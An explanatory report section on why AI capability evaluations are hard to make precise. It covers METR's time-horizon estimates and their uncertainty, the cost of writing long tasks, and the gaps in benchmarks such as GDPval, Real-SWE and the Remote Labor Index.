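Models do worse on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a staff member's opinion of a research idea is a much less precise measure than a test result, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

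Even checkable tasks become less informative as models improve. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty only briefly. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take.

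Measuring those times properly is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the time horizons. An error that affects all the tasks by the same factor shifts every model's result equally, so the doubling time stays the same. But if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also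 be wrong.

### Which weaknesses remain?

Expert comparison helps most with the problem of grading against one accepted answer, because a model can organise a report differently from the professional and still win. But the score then depends partly on the graders' taste, including in presentation. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its layout and formatting carefully raised its GDPval win rate by about five points. Real-SWE doesn't get the benefit of expert comparison, because it automatically checks whether the code does what the task requires.

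Realistic tasks also partly solve the problem of artificial prompts. Their files and goals come from real work, but task writers usually remove the need to ask the client a question, consult a colleague or work out what the task is. Real-SWE goes further by making agents find some of the requirements themselves.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover many kinds of work that older benchmarks neglect, but they leave out physical work and most work with other people. They therefore can't fill the gap in tests of management and negotiation.

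Tasks from many professionals vary more than versions of one template, but a small test can include little of that variety. GDPval's results for a single occupation are based on five tasks, half as many as Real-SWE has, so a law firm would learn very little from the win rate for lawyers about how a model would handle its own cases.
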